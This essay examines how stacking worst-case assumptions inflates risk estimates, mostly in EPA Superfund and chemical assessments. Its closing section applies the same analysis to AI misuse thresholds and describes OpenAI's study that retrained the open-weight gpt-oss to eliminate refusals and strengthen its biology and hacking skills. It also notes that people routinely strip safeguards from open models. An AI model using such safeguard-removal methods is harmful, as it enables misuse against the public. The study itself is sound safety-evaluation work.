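| Living in the same home for 30 years | 80th for farm households, 90th for homeowners, above the 95th for renters |
| Weighing 70 kg | 50th |

Hembra had reached a similar view of the guidance in 1993, calling the resulting description of exposure "conservative, but not extreme". But the auditors had not checked how closely EPA's assessors followed the guidance.

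*Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) tested EPA's exposure defaults by replacing them with distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation. Dawoud and Purucker worked for a contractor of the US Department of Energy, which had contaminated sites of its own. They compared EPA's point estimate with the simulated results for 16 combinations of exposure route and type of contaminant. EPA's estimate was within a factor of two of the simulated 95th percentile in 13 of the 16, and slightly below it in two of those 13. For carcinogens in groundwater, compounding was mild because one input, the number of years a person lives at the site, accounted for 77–92% of the variation.

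All three exceptions involved swallowing contaminated soil. In the most extreme, EPA's estimate of non-cancer harm to adults was 7.2 times the 95th percentile and about four times the highest value in the simulation. EPA assumed that adults swallow 100 milligrams of soil a day, all of it from the contaminated area. Dawoud and Purucker's distributions allowed at most 50 milligrams a day, with at most half from the contaminated area. EPA's values for these two inputs were each twice the simulation's maximum, which is enough to explain the factor of four.

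This result depends on the distributions used, and later data on how much soil children swallow count against it. Dawoud and Purucker assumed that no child swallows more than 500 milligrams a day, but EPA's 2004 paper cites analyses suggesting that the top tenth of children swallow more than 1,000. That makes the 200-milligram default look moderate. The simulation also left out the contaminant's concentration and potency, which are both important inputs.

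In *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) recalculated the risks at 141 Superfund sites using mean values for the concentration of contaminants, the length of exposure and the amount swallowed. EPA's conservative values gave risks 27 times as high. Using mean values would have made cleanup discretionary for EPA at over 40% of the sites where it was required.

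A companion article, *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997), gives a breakdown of the highest risk from swallowing soil or groundwater at each of the 67 sites that had data on average concentrations.

| | EPA's inputs | Mean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sites requiring cleanup (above 1 in 10,000) | 94% | 54% |
| Sites where cleanup is discretionary | 5% | 43% |
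| Sites generally not needing cleanup (below 1 in a million) | 1% | 3% |
| Average risk across sites | 3.8% | 0.19% |
| Median risk across sites | 0.19% | 0.011% |

So the stack changed the outcome at many sites, but more than half would have required cleanup anyway.

Viscusi and colleagues' factor of 27 compares EPA's estimates with the mean, whereas Dawoud and Purucker's factors, usually less than two, compare them with the 95th percentile. In the simulation for drinking groundwater that contains a carcinogen, EPA's estimate was 1.6 times the 95th percentile and ten times the median. An estimate can therefore be close to the intended percentile and still be many times higher than an ordinary resident's exposure.

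The 27-fold difference is harder to reconcile with EPA's statement that Superfund assessors set concentration near its mean. They use a 95% upper confidence limit on the mean, which is close to the mean when there are many samples. For groundwater, EPA's defaults are 30 years of exposure and 2 litres of water a day, compared with means of 9 years and 1.4 litres. Together, these differences explain a factor of about 4.8. If groundwater is typical, concentration must explain the rest, a factor of nearly six. The upper limit would then have been well above the mean at many sites, as can happen when assessors have few samples.

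Some of EPA's most important assumptions had no percentile. EPA generally assumed that people might one day live on a site, even if it was industrial. Of 145 sites that Viscusi and Hamilton examined, 126 had risks high enough to require cleanup, but only 86 did without counting hypothetical future residents. Hembra describes a metal-treating site in Michigan where EPA found a future risk from drinking the groundwater if people moved in, but no significant risk if the land stayed industrial. A simulation that varies only the amount of water people drink would miss this difference.

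Some of this evidence soon became outdated. *The Superfund Debate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Hamilton and Viscusi, notes that many of the issues they raised had been addressed since they began their work, though not always in ways they would like.

### Tenfold uncertainty factors

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists stack safety factors. They usually divide the highest dose at which researchers see no harm in animals by up to 10 for each gap in their knowledge. EPA recognises five gaps:

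- people differ in sensitivity;
- people may be more sensitive than animals;
- the study may have been shorter than a lifetime;
- researchers may have found only a harmful dose, not a harmless one;
- studies of some kinds of harm may be missing.

The result is a reference dose, which EPA treats as posing negligible risk. For the solvent toluene, Hembra reports a combined factor of 1,000. It covered differences between rats and people, the use of short-term results to predict long-term effects, and the shortage of data on reproduction and fetal development.

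How cautious such a product is depends on what each 10 represents. Suppose that the true ratio for each gap is lognormal, with a median of about 3.2 and a 95th percentile of 10, and that the gaps are independent. The formula for stacked percentiles then gives these results:

| Number of tenfold factors | Product of the factors | 95th percentile of the true combined ratio | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
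| 2 | 100 | 51 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 232 | 4.3 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 4,150 | 24 times |

On these assumptions, toluene's factor of 1,000 would be about four times larger than needed to cover 95% of cases. According to EPA's 2004 paper, some researchers think a factor of two or three would cover the difference between short and long studies 95% of the time, which would make the stack even more cautious. Others argue that EPA's factors may not be cautious enough.

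EPA did change its practice. Its early reference values sometimes used combined factors as high as 10,000. In 2002 an EPA panel recognised that the factors can overlap, so that two of them partly cover the same gap. It recommended that EPA avoid using the full factor of 10 for four or more gaps. If the data were so poor that the combined factor would exceed 3,000, the panel recommended setting no reference value rather than lowering the factor to 3,000.

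A reference dose is also hard to call implausible in the way a cancer estimate can be, because it does not predict how many people will fall ill. If someone's exposure is ten times the reference dose, an assessor knows that part of the safety margin is gone, but not how likely harm is.

### Comparisons with human data

In 1989 Adam Finkel, a researcher at the US institute Resources for the Future, argued that critics of conservatism had overlooked evidence in favour of the existing methods. Scientists had reasonably reliable data on both animals and people for about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride. One research group had found that conservative estimates of potency based on animal data agreed fairly well, on average, with the potencies seen in people.

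Harvard researchers had also concluded that the linear model was not unduly conservative on average. For many chemicals, the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones, so a straight line could understate the risk.

This comparison is the most direct evidence against the charge of large exaggeration, but it has limits. Finkel acknowledged that two dozen substances are a narrow basis for generalising. He also noted that the human figures might be too low, because they generally came from small groups of relatively healthy workers. The comparison also leaves out chemicals that cause tumours in mice but are harmless to people, because researchers can measure a substance's potency in people only if it causes enough cancer to detect. Animal-based estimates would exaggerate risk the most for these chemicals. EPA's 1986 guidelines accepted that a chemical's true potency "could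 be as low as zero."

An official estimate could also be less cautious than its nominal level, as with the solvent methylene chloride. EPA had lowered its potency figure for the chemical to a ninth of its original value. An uncertainty analysis by researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences then suggested that, if EPA wanted a 95th percentile, it should instead have multiplied the original figure by about 1.5.

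Finkel accepted that stacking upper bounds makes an underestimate much less likely, but argued that rare high values can still matter a great deal. For example, in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, only about 20% had levels of radon, a radioactive gas, above the average of about 10 picocuries per litre. He was less willing to defend worst-case assumptions about exposure that assessors could easily check against reliable data.

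EPA's 2004 paper cites the National Research Council's 1994 report for a similar conclusion, that little empirical evidence suggests EPA's estimates were markedly higher than the usual benchmarks of the 95th or 99th percentile. This closely resembles the argument in the appendix that a single committee member wrote, so the whole committee may not have shared it. Finding little evidence that the estimates were exaggerated is also weaker than finding evidence that they were accurate.

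### Risks that the estimates left out

Finkel also pointed out that assessments commonly ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water. The assessments also treated people as if they were as alike as inbred laboratory rodents, although some are much more susceptible to carcinogens than others.

Viscusi and Hamilton criticized EPA's conservatism but agreed that Superfund assessments left out any extra harm from chemicals acting together. They found that this omission might matter more for some groups. Minority residents living within a mile of a Superfund site had an average of 11.4 polluting facilities or sites near them, compared with 6.3 for white residents. Hembra also reports a concern that the focus on cancer may have given too little weight to breathing problems, skin rashes and birth defects.

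Even high-end exposure defaults missed some people. EPA's default of 200 milligrams of soil a day covers children who swallow soil by putting dirty hands or toys in their mouths. EPA did not routinely include children who deliberately eat soil, at rates of up to 5,000 milligrams a day.

Cogliano also found that, for chemicals that act separately, central estimates of the combined risk differed from the sum of the upper bounds by a factor of only two to five. This answers the objection that adding many upper bounds produces an absurd total. It does not show that each chemical's upper bound was reasonable, or cover chemicals that make each other more harmful.

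Omissions from a risk estimate may offset some of its caution, but an assessor cannot count on the two cancelling out. By 1996, the Superfund equations that Dawoud and Purucker tested included vapours from household water and absorption through the skin in the shower. EPA had therefore filled one of the gaps that Finkel identified, so that gap no longer justified using cautious inputs to make up for it.

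### EPA's guidance by 2004

By 2004, EPA's policy was to aim for high-end estimates, at around the 90th percentile or above, and to report central estimates beside them. Superfund managers based cleanup decisions on the reasonable maximum exposure but also saw figures for an average person. Assessors were supposed to use default assumptions only where they lacked good data for the site. For drinking water, Congress had required EPA to publish the expected or central risk along with appropriate upper and lower bounds.

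The draft cancer guidelines still called for a linear model when a chemical causes mutations or when scientists do not know how it causes cancer. Assessors could use a nonlinear model if they had enough evidence about the mechanism, as they did for chloroform.

EPA admitted that its assessments did not always describe the range of risk as explicitly as its policies required. When regulating pesticides, however, it had begun to adjust for caution in other parts of the assessment. If the data clearly overstated exposure, as they could for farm workers, EPA might regulate at the 70th or 80th percentile. If the data were probably close to actual exposure, as for some foods, it regulated at percentiles as high as the 99.9th.

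## When is it right to err on the high side?

An agency has good reason to act cautiously when underestimating a risk would do more harm than overestimating it. This supports one margin of safety for the decision as a whole, but not a separate margin on every input, because those margins compound. Both sides of the American debate in the 1980s and 1990s wanted officials to see the range of possible risks and choose openly how cautious to be. They disagreed about how much existing estimates exaggerated risk, and about what an assessor should do when nobody knows which scientific model is right.

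### The case for expected values

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted policy-makers to base most decisions about health risks on the expected value. In their example, a chemical probably poses a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the risk is ten times higher. Most agencies would have used the higher figure, although it was probably wrong. Using the most likely figure would ignore the chance of the higher risk. The expected value, about 2 in 100,000, takes account of both possibilities.

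The choice between high-end and average risk estimates matters most when someone has to pick between hazards. Suppose a person must be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A carries a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to carry a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. An assessor who compared high-end estimates, say the 99th percentiles, would choose A. But the average risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so choosing A doubles the person's chance of getting cancer.

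Some defenders of upper bounds replied that people are averse to risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered with the example of fire insurance. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although their expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because losing the house would hurt them badly, even if they don't believe a fire is likely. Risk aversion makes no difference in the case of the two chemicals. Only the overall probability matters there, because the person either gets cancer or doesn't.

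They treated the special dread of cancer in the same way. If society thinks cancer is a worse death than a heart attack, it can give each cancer death more weight when it compares costs and benefits. Exaggerating the number of deaths would express that preference only indirectly, and would mislead anyone who used the number for another purpose.

The weak point of this approach is that it needs probabilities that are hard to estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that at several critical steps, such as extrapolating from animals to people, there was no objective way to judge which estimate was right, so assessors would have to ask multiple experts for subjective probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore called thorough use of expected values a long-range goal. In the meantime, they asked for more realistic exposure assumptions and a wider range of reported estimates.

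### Distorted rankings

If every estimate were ten times too high, regulators would still know which hazard to tackle first. Uneven exaggeration is more damaging because it can change the order. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, substance A is truly twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, so B looks more dangerous. The last column of the table shows the estimates after a sceptical reader, who has learned that official figures are inflated, divides them all by ten.

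| | True risk | Overstatement | Reported risk | Reported risk ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance A | 2 | 2 times | 4 | 0.4 |
| Substance B | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 1 |

B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers will switch to A and the risk will double. The sceptic's approach of dividing both estimates by ten is no better, because it leaves the order wrong and makes A look five times safer than it is.

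Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted this kind of discounting by policy-makers who hear assessors "always cry wolf". They thought such officials would rely more on other considerations, such as what an industry could afford or short-term political pressure. They gave no evidence of how often this happened.

Exaggeration is likely to be uneven because the least understood hazards leave the most room for it. In the debate over car air bags, experts regarded estimates that differed by a factor of two as very far apart, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100. The air bag estimates were closer because good statistics on road deaths limited how wrong anyone could be. New products also leave more room for high assumptions than old ones, because nobody yet knows how people will use them. The risks of the old products they would replace may go unassessed.

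This was also the criticism that Finkel took most seriously in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, though he defended many of EPA's methods. Suppose an assessor assumes that someone lives at the fence of each of two plants. The first plant's estimated risk is 1 in 10,000, but nobody lives near its fence. The second's is 1 in 100,000, which is nearly correct. The first plant looks ten times as dangerous, and an investigator comparing the two may never learn that its estimate is the less credible one.

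Some advocates of EPA's cautious cancer model argued that applying it to every chemical at least let regulators compare risks on a common scale. Belzer rejected this in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), arguing that the model's hidden bias was greatest where the true risk was lowest. Belzer was an economist at the White House budget office, which had publicly attacked the agencies' conservatism the year before.

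The best-documented example of uneven caution ended well. In 1985 EPA decided to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. Critics objected that removing lead was likely to add benzene. EPA had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating in a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million to city air with a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near everyday exposures, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were about them. Comparing the two estimates directly would have made lead look too safe.

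The comparison did not stop the rule. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cancers a year, whereas the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Further analysis suggested that removing lead would reduce benzene overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol. So the case shows how caution could have distorted a decision, although this one did not go wrong.

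Belzer described two cases in which caution may have increased risk. In the first, EPA set very low limits for 25 chemicals in waste, then learned that ozone-depleting refrigerants could contain traces of two of these chemicals. Anyone who recovered the refrigerant for recycling would have had to treat it as hazardous waste, but anyone who vented it would not. EPA quickly suspended the rule for these refrigerants.

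The second case was the ban on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that protected grain from vermin and mould. Some moulds produce aflatoxin, a potent natural carcinogen. By Belzer's figures, the aflatoxin in one peanut butter sandwich posed about 75 times the cancer risk of a day's dietary exposure to the fumigant. Belzer claimed only that people may have eaten more aflatoxin after the ban, and the comparison does not show that they did.

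### Plausible conservatism

Finkel later wrote the fullest defence of erring on the high side, in Appendix N-1 of the 1994 National Academies report, on behalf of the committee members who shared his view. He proposed that EPA first decide which models knowledgeable scientists found plausible, and then adopt the one that tended to give the highest risk estimates. EPA would replace that default once scientists generally agreed that a different model was now the most cautious plausible one.

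Finkel's main argument was that the two kinds of error are not equally bad. An industry coalition had mocked EPA's Superfund estimates by likening them to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, near Washington. Finkel thought the example supported his argument, because a traveller would rather be ten minutes early for a plane than ten minutes late. If she heard that the queue for tickets might take 20 minutes or no time at all, she would allow 20 minutes, provided that a wait that long was plausible.

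He believed Congress had the same preference. The Clean Air Act called for "an ample margin of safety" and covered pollutants that might reasonably be expected to cause harm as well as those known to do so. This preference does not depend on the price society puts on a life. Whether society would spend one dollar or a billion to save each life, it would still have to decide which way to err when it did not know how many lives were at stake.

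Finkel's second argument was that factors assessors do not yet know about, such as unsuspected routes of exposure or chemicals that make each other more harmful, would more often raise a risk than lower it. He granted that people could also turn out to be more resistant than expected. Belzer objected that when analysts added new routes to their assessments, they extended the worst-case assumptions to those routes too.

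An allowance for what an assessment leaves out is reasonable, but stacking worst-case assumptions is a poor way to make one. The allowance it produces grows with the number of uncertain inputs in the calculation, so, other things being equal, the assessments that leave out the least get the largest allowance.

The third argument was that an assessor cannot find the mean without first exploring the upper tail, because rare high values raise the mean so much. If a risk is either zero or some high value, depending on which theory is right, the mean depends entirely on the high value and its probability. Finkel also warned that the "central" estimates his opponents favoured were often medians or most likely values, which can fall well below the mean.

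He was right about this, but that is a reason to calculate the upper bound, not to report it as the answer. Even according to the appendix, the cautious figure may be "only an input to a subsequent process".

Plausible conservatism is also narrower than its name suggests. In his National Academies appendix, Finkel separates prudence from misestimation. An assessor who aims for the 95th percentile and reaches it is being prudent, but one who lands on the 99.9th instead has been more cautious than intended, which Finkel opposed. He criticised EPA for implying that its results were 95th percentiles when they combined several 95th-percentile inputs and might be more extreme. Where assessors could describe the range of an input, he wanted them to report the whole distribution so that decision-makers could choose how cautious to be. However, he did not accept the critics' charge of "cascading conservatism".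 As described earlier, he argued that if the inputs are uncertain enough, each extra step makes the result less conservative relative to the mean.

### The reply in Appendix N-2

Other members of the same committee answered him in the National Academies' Appendix N-2, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They objected to making caution a test that new science must pass before it can replace a default, though not to cautious defaults themselves. Such a test, they argued, would make defaults too hard to replace and discourage the research.

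Their example was formaldehyde, for which EPA's default method gave an upper-bound cancer risk of 1.6 in 100 for people breathing one part per million. Researchers then measured how much of the chemical reached the relevant tissue. The bound fell to 2.8 in 1,000 with rat data and to 3.3 in 10,000, about a 48th of the original, with monkey data. Finkel expected a cautious default to have a milder effect on research. He believed that scientists already spent far more effort testing less cautious theories than more cautious ones, so starting high would put that effort to use. Neither appendix includes measurements of how a default affects research.

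Their second objection was to reporting any single estimate, cautious or not. The traveller, they wrote, would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of traffic adding 10 to 30 more, and that the chance of it taking over an hour is below 5%. If assessors report only one number based on cautious assumptions, whoever chooses the assumptions determines the policy.

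The two sides did agree that an assessor should not report only the average when a risk is either near zero or unacceptably high, depending on which of two incompatible theories is true. This counts against a simple expected-value rule. Finkel thought the average would confuse a decision-maker because it matches neither theory.

Chemical B's expected risk of 1 in 20,000 is enough to show that it is a better choice than A. If a study could reveal whether B is harmful before anyone had to choose, people would use B in the 95% of cases where it proved harmless and A in the other 5%. The overall risk would then be 5% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 200,000. That is a tenth of the risk of using B without the study, and nobody could work it out from the average alone. Nichols and Zeckhauser could have agreed with this, since they too wanted assessors to report the alternative estimates with a probability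 for each.

### What unequal costs justify

The traveller's choice can be worked out exactly if costs rise steadily with each minute. Let p be the chance that the journey takes longer than she has allowed. Allowing one more minute saves her a minute of lateness with probability p and wastes a minute of waiting with probability 1 − p. She has allowed enough when the two balance:

p × (cost of a minute late) = (1 − p) × (cost of a minute early)

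If being late is 19 times as bad as being early, p is 1 in 20, and she should allow for the 95th percentile of journey time. This is an expected-value calculation. She weights honest probabilities by how bad each error would be, and she can leave early without believing that the traffic will be bad.

She needs to choose a percentile for the whole journey. Suppose the journey has three stages, a drive, a ticket queue and a security check, and their times vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To reach the 95th percentile of the total, she should add about 28 minutes to the average time. If she instead allows for the 95th percentile of each stage, she will add 49 minutes and reach the 99.8th percentile of the total. That margin would make sense only if being late were about 460 times as bad as being early.

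Multiplying upper bounds has the same effect. For three independent and equally variable lognormal inputs, multiplying their 95th percentiles turns a 19 to 1 preference for overestimating the risk into one of about 460 to 1. With five inputs, it becomes about 8,500 to 1. Someone might hold a preference that strong, but nobody who chose the inputs one at a time has said they do.

The traveller's example is also limited because she loses only time by waiting. Finkel described the harm from overestimating a risk as money spent unnecessarily. He mentioned the theory that wasted money itself harms health by making people poorer, but thought it rested on disputed data. His argument is strongest when caution costs only money. It is much weaker for chemicals A and B, for competing pesticides, and for lead and benzene, because there the alternative is another risk to health, and more caution about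 one risk means less caution about the other.

### Who should choose the margin?

These arguments suggest that assessors should estimate the risk and officials should decide how much protection to provide. A 1983 National Academies report had already assigned judgments about acceptable risk and reasonable cost to risk management, the stage at which an agency chooses what to do. Belzer wanted any margin of safety to appear openly in the final decision. Separating the two tasks also protects the science, as Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out, because officials cannot adjust the estimate to suit the policy they want.

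Finkel doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly. He argued that officials who receive only a central estimate do not know what they need to guard against. If they multiply every such estimate by the same safety factor, they will be far too cautious about some hazards and not cautious enough about others. A best estimate also contains a value judgment, because it reflects a choice about how to weigh overestimates against underestimates. Finkel also argued that his opponents contradicted themselves. They wanted officials to be free of value judgments made during the assessment, yet they held that only scientists could weigh which models were plausible, and called that weighing "highly judgmental".

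His objection is sound for the choice between models, where scientists may have no agreed way to assign probabilities. It is weak for inputs such as how much water people drink or how long they stay in one house. Assessors can describe those with a distribution, and an official can then choose a percentile of the result. Much compounding comes from such inputs. EPA said in a later policy that its managers need to understand each assessment's strengths and limitations and explain them to the public, which is hard to do if the caution is spread across the inputs.

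### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Nichols and Zeckhauser also considered whether society should be more cautious than an individual. Suppose A and B are pesticides, and a million people will be exposed to whichever one EPA allows. At the risks given earlier, A would cause about 100 cancers a year. B would have a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of causing 1,000. (The article prints 10 and 100 cases, a tenth of what its own figures imply, but the comparison is the same.) B averages 50 cases, so it is the better choice if every case counts equally.

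Some people believe that a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate deaths. One proposal was to measure the loss as the square of the number killed. A, with 100 deaths, then has a loss of 100², or 10,000, while B, with a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, has an expected loss of 5% of 1,000², or 50,000. A therefore becomes the better choice, as it does whenever the loss rises faster than about the 1.3 power of the number of deaths.

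Nichols and Zeckhauser were extremely sceptical of rules that give extra weight to deaths that occur together. One such rule, the square rule, implies that society should do no more to prevent a million separate deaths than to prevent one accident that kills a thousand people. They also considered the issue largely irrelevant to environmental carcinogens, which cause scattered cases that nobody can tell apart from ordinary variation. The issue remains open for hazards that can kill many people at once.

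Someone who accepts the square rule still needs to know the probability. If B had a 0.5% chance of causing 1,000 cancers, rather than a 5% chance, its score would fall to 5,000 and B would again be preferable to A. An assessor who reported only the bad outcome would give the same answer in both cases. So an aversion to catastrophe can justify a more cautious choice, but it should be counted in the value placed on the outcome, as with the dread of cancer.

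The average loss from a rare catastrophe is proportional to its probability, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the average loss. This is a practical problem because assessors usually have the least data about such events. A decision-maker who distrusts the average might reasonably set a limit on the probability of disaster and reject anything above it. But that rule also requires a probability for the final result, which stacking upper bounds doesn't provide.

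Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution when better information is coming. A regulator can approve a product later but cannot undo illnesses it has already caused. Appendix N-2 argues that officials should consider delaying some decisions while research continues. But waiting is cautious only if the harm has not yet begun. If people are already breathing the pollutant, doing nothing amounts to deciding that the present risk is acceptable, as Finkel observed of reserving judgment in general.

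### The logic of screening

Screening is the one use of stacked upper bounds that both appendices endorsed. EPA had to assess at least 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of them poorly studied and perhaps posing little risk, and it could not fully analyze each one. A deliberately high estimate lets it set some aside quickly, because if even the upper bound on a risk is below the level of concern, the risk itself is too. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it used a worst-case test to clear a model for release.

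Failing a worst-case screen does not show that a hazard's risk is too high. Suppose the level of concern is 1 in a million, and an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of three independent lognormal inputs, each with a geometric standard deviation of 3. If the result is 1 in 100,000, the hazard fails the screen by a factor of ten. But the true 95th percentile of the risk is about 1 in a million, and the mean is about 1 in 3.7 million. A closer study might well clear the hazard.

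A low result is reliable only if the bound is sound. It doesn't rule out a serious risk if the assessor has left out an important route to harm, or if an input has a rare, enormous value beyond its 95th percentile. With two inputs distributed like the soil samples described earlier, the stacked estimate is 1, while the average is about 379. Screeners therefore have to check that each high value really is high, which matters more than how many they multiply.

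A screen can also be so cautious that almost nothing passes it. It then saves little work, and people may be tempted to treat a failure as evidence of a real hazard. Belzer added up the upper-bound risks that EPA had listed for the chemicals in one wood-preserving waste and got a lifetime cancer risk of 42, although a probability cannot be higher than 1. Such a total could justify a closer look at the waste, but it cannot be an estimate of anyone's chance of getting cancer.

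## Which worst-case assumptions do AI misuse assessments combine?

Anyone who assesses AI misuse has to make assumptions about the attacker, elicitation and the pathway, and also choose the test conditions, such as whether the model's safeguards are on and whether anybody defends the target. Developers can be cautious about all four, but their written thresholds usually aren't. A common combination is to define a dangerous capability by the help it would give a weak attacker, then test for it with a strong attacker's methods.

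Researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these assumptions. It was negligible in some tests but raised scores from zero to above those of human experts in others.

### The attacker's skill, money and time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs added safeguards, has two capability thresholds. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new pathways.

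To reach the High threshold in biology, a model must give "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", enough for them to create known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done without the model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar, fairly realistic assumptions about attackers' skill and money when they wrote their thresholds. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set one threshold for weapons of mass destruction at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. It set a higher one at the point where a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025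 refers to actors with low to medium resources. None of these thresholds describes the best-funded attackers in the world.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking takes little account of the attacker. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI says Astra can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction, if it has "the right tools and access". Getting those tools and that access is part of an attacker's job, and this wording assumes the attacker has already done it.

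OpenAI was also cautious about how much proof it needed. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. Less than four weeks later, after gathering more evidence, it decided that Astra did meet the threshold, so the cautious first reading was correct.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework that August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the company still used the Critical threshold in November, when it rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

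A single threshold can't describe every attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that each actor starts with part of what an attack requires. A state may already have laboratories, a criminal group may have money and staff, and a novice may have almost nothing. The same model can therefore add very different amounts of risk depending on who uses it.

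CSIS wants the US government to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. It likens this to the misuse guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, which is based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from tools people already have. Such tests would cost more than a single worst-case test, because evaluators would have to recruit several kinds of participant and a comparison group for each. But unlike a test with one all-powerful attacker, they would show who gains from the model.

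### How hard testers push the model

OpenAI's framework calls for maximal elicitation, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on a web forum, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. Outsiders therefore have to look at each test to see how hard OpenAI tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring realistic assumptions. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what misuse actors could realistically achieve. The Code acknowledges that some of these actors could not bring out everything a model can do. Because this is only a minimum, a developer who assumes a stronger attacker also complies.

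Anthropic's May 2025 policy combined the two approaches. Testers had to account for the software tools, retraining and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. They also had to test versions of the model without safety training, because attackers might get around that training or steal the model.

Whether an attacker could realistically remove a model's safeguards depends largely on how the developer releases it. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why these protections are unreliable for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Users can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.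 People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Assuming that an attacker faces no refusals is therefore hardly conservative for an open-weight model.

### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Its usual tests would have measured the model as released, but a determined attacker could modify it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to produce the most dangerous version that such an attacker could make.

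The assumed attacker had machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker's only limit was being unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss further by rewarding it for complying with requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then built up its skill in biology by training it on specialist questions with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity by training it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

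They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Below o3 |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same as o3 on average |
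| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | No model solved any without hints |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the retrained model fell short of o3, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The table clearly supports the conclusion for hacking, but the two models were close in biology and roughly level on SecureBio's tests.

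Of the study's individual assumptions, removing refusals had the largest effect. Together with the web browser, it accounted for most of the improvement in biology. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's released models scored about 0% because they always refused. After the extra training, gpt-oss scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Neither of these helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused in the hacking tests, and in 74% of cases the retrained model didn't try to use the browser. Most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early on a promising approach.

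More elaborate elicitation added very little. For the hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues tried training the model on successful solutions from another model and letting it choose among several next steps. Neither raised its score by more than four percentage points. In biology, they had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, which did not help.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles at least once if it had 367 tries at each. A well-funded attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to afford that many tries, so assuming unlimited attempts is realistic for that part of an attack. The same assumption is very cautious for the part that takes place on a live network, where hundreds of attempts would probably attract attention.

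OpenAI in effect combined a threshold about novices with the assumption of a skilled attacker. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, which helped them estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. Assuming a skilled attacker made the reassuring result more convincing, but a worrying result would not have shown that a real novice could get the same help.

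The combination makes some sense because attackers can share their work. Once one expert has retrained an open-weight model, novices can download the result without the expert's money or skill. They would still need to use it well, and the study did not test whether they could.

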